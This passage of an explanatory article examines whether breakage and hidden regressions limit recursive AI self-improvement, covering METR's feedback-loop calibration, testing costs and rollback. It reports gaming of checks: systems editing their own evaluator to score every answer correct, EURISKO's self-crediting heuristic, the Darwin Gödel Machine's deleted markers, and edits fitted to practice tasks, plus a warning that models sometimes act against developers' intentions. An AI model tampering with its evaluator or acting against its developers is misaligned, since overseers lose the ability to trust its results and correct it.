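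- **Diminishing returns from more agents.** A researcher can make good use of three or four agents, and some people can manage 30 or 40, but few could think of useful work for 300 every day. Copies of similar models also tend to propose similar solutions.
- **Resources and politics.** People will still decide which projects get billions of dollars' worth of computing.

Only the argument about narrow research involves breakage, in the form of silent regressions in abilities other than the one being improved. Lambert says that more than 90% of the challenge in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful one, is in the last 1% to 3% of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things.

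Diminishing returns make it easier for breakage to stop acceleration, because running the same idea twice adds little. If a company runs ten times as many agents but they produce only twice as many different ideas, halving viability cancels the increase. In Ning and colleagues' experiments, specialised agents found more improvements than identical ones, so the loss from duplicated ideas is real, but developers can reduce it.

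METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before. This is compatible with Lambert's view, because he expected a huge step in 2026 but predicts that the acceleration won't continue. A second doubling would be much harder to reconcile with that prediction.

### Finding what breaks and fixing it

Anthropic treats breakage as a normal part of progress. In its article, the company writes that transformative ideas arrive years apart, and that in between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude now does much of that work, and over the past year staff have corrected it or taken over from it less and less often.

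On this evidence, the condition for a slowdown isn't met. The typical engineer merges eight times as much code as in 2024, so the amount of working code would shrink only if the share that works fell below an eighth of its old value, for example from 90% to below about 11%. The rest of the software industry is also making far more changes. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, recorded about a billion saved changes in 2025 and was on course for about 14 billion in 2026. Many of those are probably trivial, but a fourteenfold fall in the share that work would be very hard to miss.

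A falling correction rate is weaker evidence that Claude is improving than it looks, because people correct only the faults they notice. Suppose a tenth of Claude's changes contain a fault and engineers notice half of them, so they correct 5% of changes. If they then have far more code to read and notice only a fifth of the faults, they correct 2%, even though a tenth of the changes still contain a fault.

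Models may also be worse at repair than at other skills. Cunningham and colleagues note that in recent reports on Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the models generally beat people at optimisation problems but solved few of the complex debugging problems. Newer models may do better.

Breakage can also stay common without holding back progress if people keep giving models harder work. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. According to figures Anthropic cites, this length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and 12 hours a year after that. If engineers always gave models tasks at this limit, viability would stay flat, with half of the attempts failing every year, but the mean gain would rise because each success in 2026 would replace 12 hours of work instead of four minutes.

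### Limits that don't depend on breakage

In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" and ask how strongly gains in AI feed back into further gains. The note accompanies the paper they wrote with Cunningham's other co-authors. In the paper's calibrated version, acceleration sustains itself if:

return to research × extra research effort per unit of capability × capability from better algorithms > 1

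The return to research is how fast algorithms improve divided by how fast research effort grows. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the paper sets the return at 1. The last factor is about 6.5, because making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The middle factor therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, which gives the paper's threshold of about 15% per point.

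The paper bases its estimate of 9% on Anthropic staff's reports of a fourfold gain in output. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model available when coding agents were new, and a 9% gain per point compounds to about fourfold over 16 points. The product is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6, so the loop is well short of the threshold.

A constant rate of breakage leaves this product unchanged, while falling viability would reduce the middle factor. To explain the whole gap between 9% and 15%, viability would have to drop by about 5% of its value with each point, or by more than half over 16 points. Staff were correcting Claude less often during much of that period, so a fall that large is unlikely unless most of the damage was hidden. The calculation is rough, and the METR researchers call their calibration a first draft.

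Other limits could stop an acceleration even if every edit worked. A loop might run short of data, or of compute for training and experiments. AI might also speed up only part of the process, in which case the remaining parts would limit the overall gain (Amdahl's law). Some programs also have little left to improve. Yampolskiy gives the example of an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster. It might gain 20% the first time it optimises its own code, 3% the second time and soon nothing.

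The METR researchers don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues concludes that existing systems have not yet shown reliably accelerating self-improvement. It names three main constraints: feedback quality, updates that interfere with one another, and a lack of independent validation. All three make harmful edits harder to detect, and this difficulty is the strongest reason to think breakage will keep slowing self-improvement.

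### Damage that tests miss

Rollback works only on damage that somebody notices. Yampolskiy worries that bugs that don't affect performance will accumulate over generations until the system malfunctions, misjudges its successors or breaks down completely. If each accepted edit has a 1% chance of adding such a bug, a system will contain about ten on average after 1,000 edits. By then, undoing a bug from edit 12 by restoring edit 11 would throw away hundreds of later improvements.

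Tests can also be too noisy to show small losses. He changed only the blank space in one part of a model's instructions, which should make no difference, and Phi-4-mini's score on 240 questions changed by between −1.7 and +4.2 points. That test could not detect an edit that lowered the score by one point.

Both problems have fairly good answers. Comparing every tenth or twentieth version with a much older one reveals small losses once they have added up. A developer who finds an old bug can usually fix it in the current version without losing later work, as Bun's team did with its 19 regressions, and a bug that never affects anything doesn't slow progress.

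Testing on fresh tasks helps with damage from tuning a system to its tests. The agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* completed more tasks after some of its edits, though the gain never exceeded two standard errors. A reserved set of tasks did not confirm the gain, so the agent withdrew the edits, explaining that they had been fitted to the tasks it had practised on. A reserved set loses this value if the system uses it too often, because edits that happen to suit it are more likely to survive.

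None of this protects an ability that nobody tests. For example, Anthropic warns that today's models occasionally act against their developers' intentions, and that this could become more frequent and harder to understand as models build their successors. That would be a grave failure, but it wouldn't necessarily slow self-improvement, since a model can become less trustworthy while it gets better at AI research.

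### Tests that cost more as systems grow

A coding agent can run its tests in minutes, but the full effect of a change to training code may appear only after developers train a large model. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for pretraining by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 at the largest scale. Tests on small models would therefore understate the benefit of many of the most valuable changes, and they could miss harm that appears only at large scale.

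The computing needed for each test may also grow faster than the supply. The paper cites estimates that training runs have used four to five times as much computing each year since 2010, while the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year. If the computing needed for a full test grew 4.5-fold a year and a company's chips grew 3.3-fold, the company could run 27% fewer full tests each year than the year before. This would reduce the number of attempts in the formula, which could slow progress even if viability stayed the same.

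Developers can avoid most full tests by screening changes with smaller tests first, then testing the survivors together. Suppose 20 changes have passed the smaller tests and each still has a 1% chance of doing harm. There is an 82% chance that all 20 are harmless, so one full test usually clears them all. If it shows a problem and only one change is responsible, developers can find that change in about five more full tests by repeatedly testing half of the remaining suspects. That averages about two full tests instead of 20. The advantage disappears if many of the changes are harmful, or if they do damage only in combination.

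Thorough tests also take time. In Burtsev's model, when research is very fast, a self-amplifying gain grows at a rate of at most about ln(R)/τ, where R is the loop's reproduction number and τ is the delay before an improvement returns in a successor system. At that rate, with R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, the gain doubles about every ten months. If testing adds three months, it doubles about every 15 months. The loop is slower but still self-amplifying, because the delay doesn't affect R. If the extra tests also raised the share of each gain that reaches the successor by about 22%, growth would be as fast as before.

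The hardest cases are those with no easy, reliable test at any scale. Chen and colleagues rank ways of checking an improvement from formal proof, the strongest, down to a model's opinion of its own work, and find that systems with stronger checks have shown stronger self-improvement. Checking can be much easier than inventing, so a weaker system can often verify what a stronger one produces. For example, anyone can time a program to see whether it runs faster, but there is no such simple way to check whether a research direction will produce useful results in two years. Progress may therefore continue quickly where results are easy to check and slow down elsewhere, which Cunningham and colleagues also consider likely.

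### Edits to the evaluator

The most dangerous edit is one to the code that decides which edits to keep. Yampolskiy cites the AI researcher Hugo de Garis, who noted that no higher part of a system judges its top-level structures. Suppose a system scores itself by counting correct answers, and an edit makes it count every answer as correct. The next version scores 100%, and so does every later one, however bad. Because the score never falls, the system never rolls back the edit. Measured viability is perfect while true viability may be close to zero, and extra attempts only produce more unchecked edits. EURISKO's self-crediting heuristic and the Darwin Gödel Machine's deleted markers were small versions of this failure.

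The usual answer is to prevent the system from changing its evaluator. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all of the work they surveyed does something like this, either by keeping the evaluator fixed or by having people audit the results. Yampolskiy also considers whether some code, such as the part that verifies changes, should stay the same across generations, like stretches of DNA that many species share.

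A fixed evaluator eventually limits self-improvement. SWE-bench went from very hard to nearly solved in about two years. A solved benchmark can still show that a new agent has lost an old skill, but it can't show that the agent has gained a new one, so someone has to write a harder test. If only people can do that, self-improvement can't go faster than they can write tests.

A system could help improve the evaluator if developers tested each new version on a held-out set of programs that the system can't change. The set might contain 200 programs with known faults and 200 sound ones. If the current evaluator catches 120 of the faulty programs, a replacement would have to catch more without rejecting more of the sound ones. People would still need to update the set as new kinds of fault appeared, but maintaining a few hundred well-understood examples would take far less work than reviewing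 every edit.
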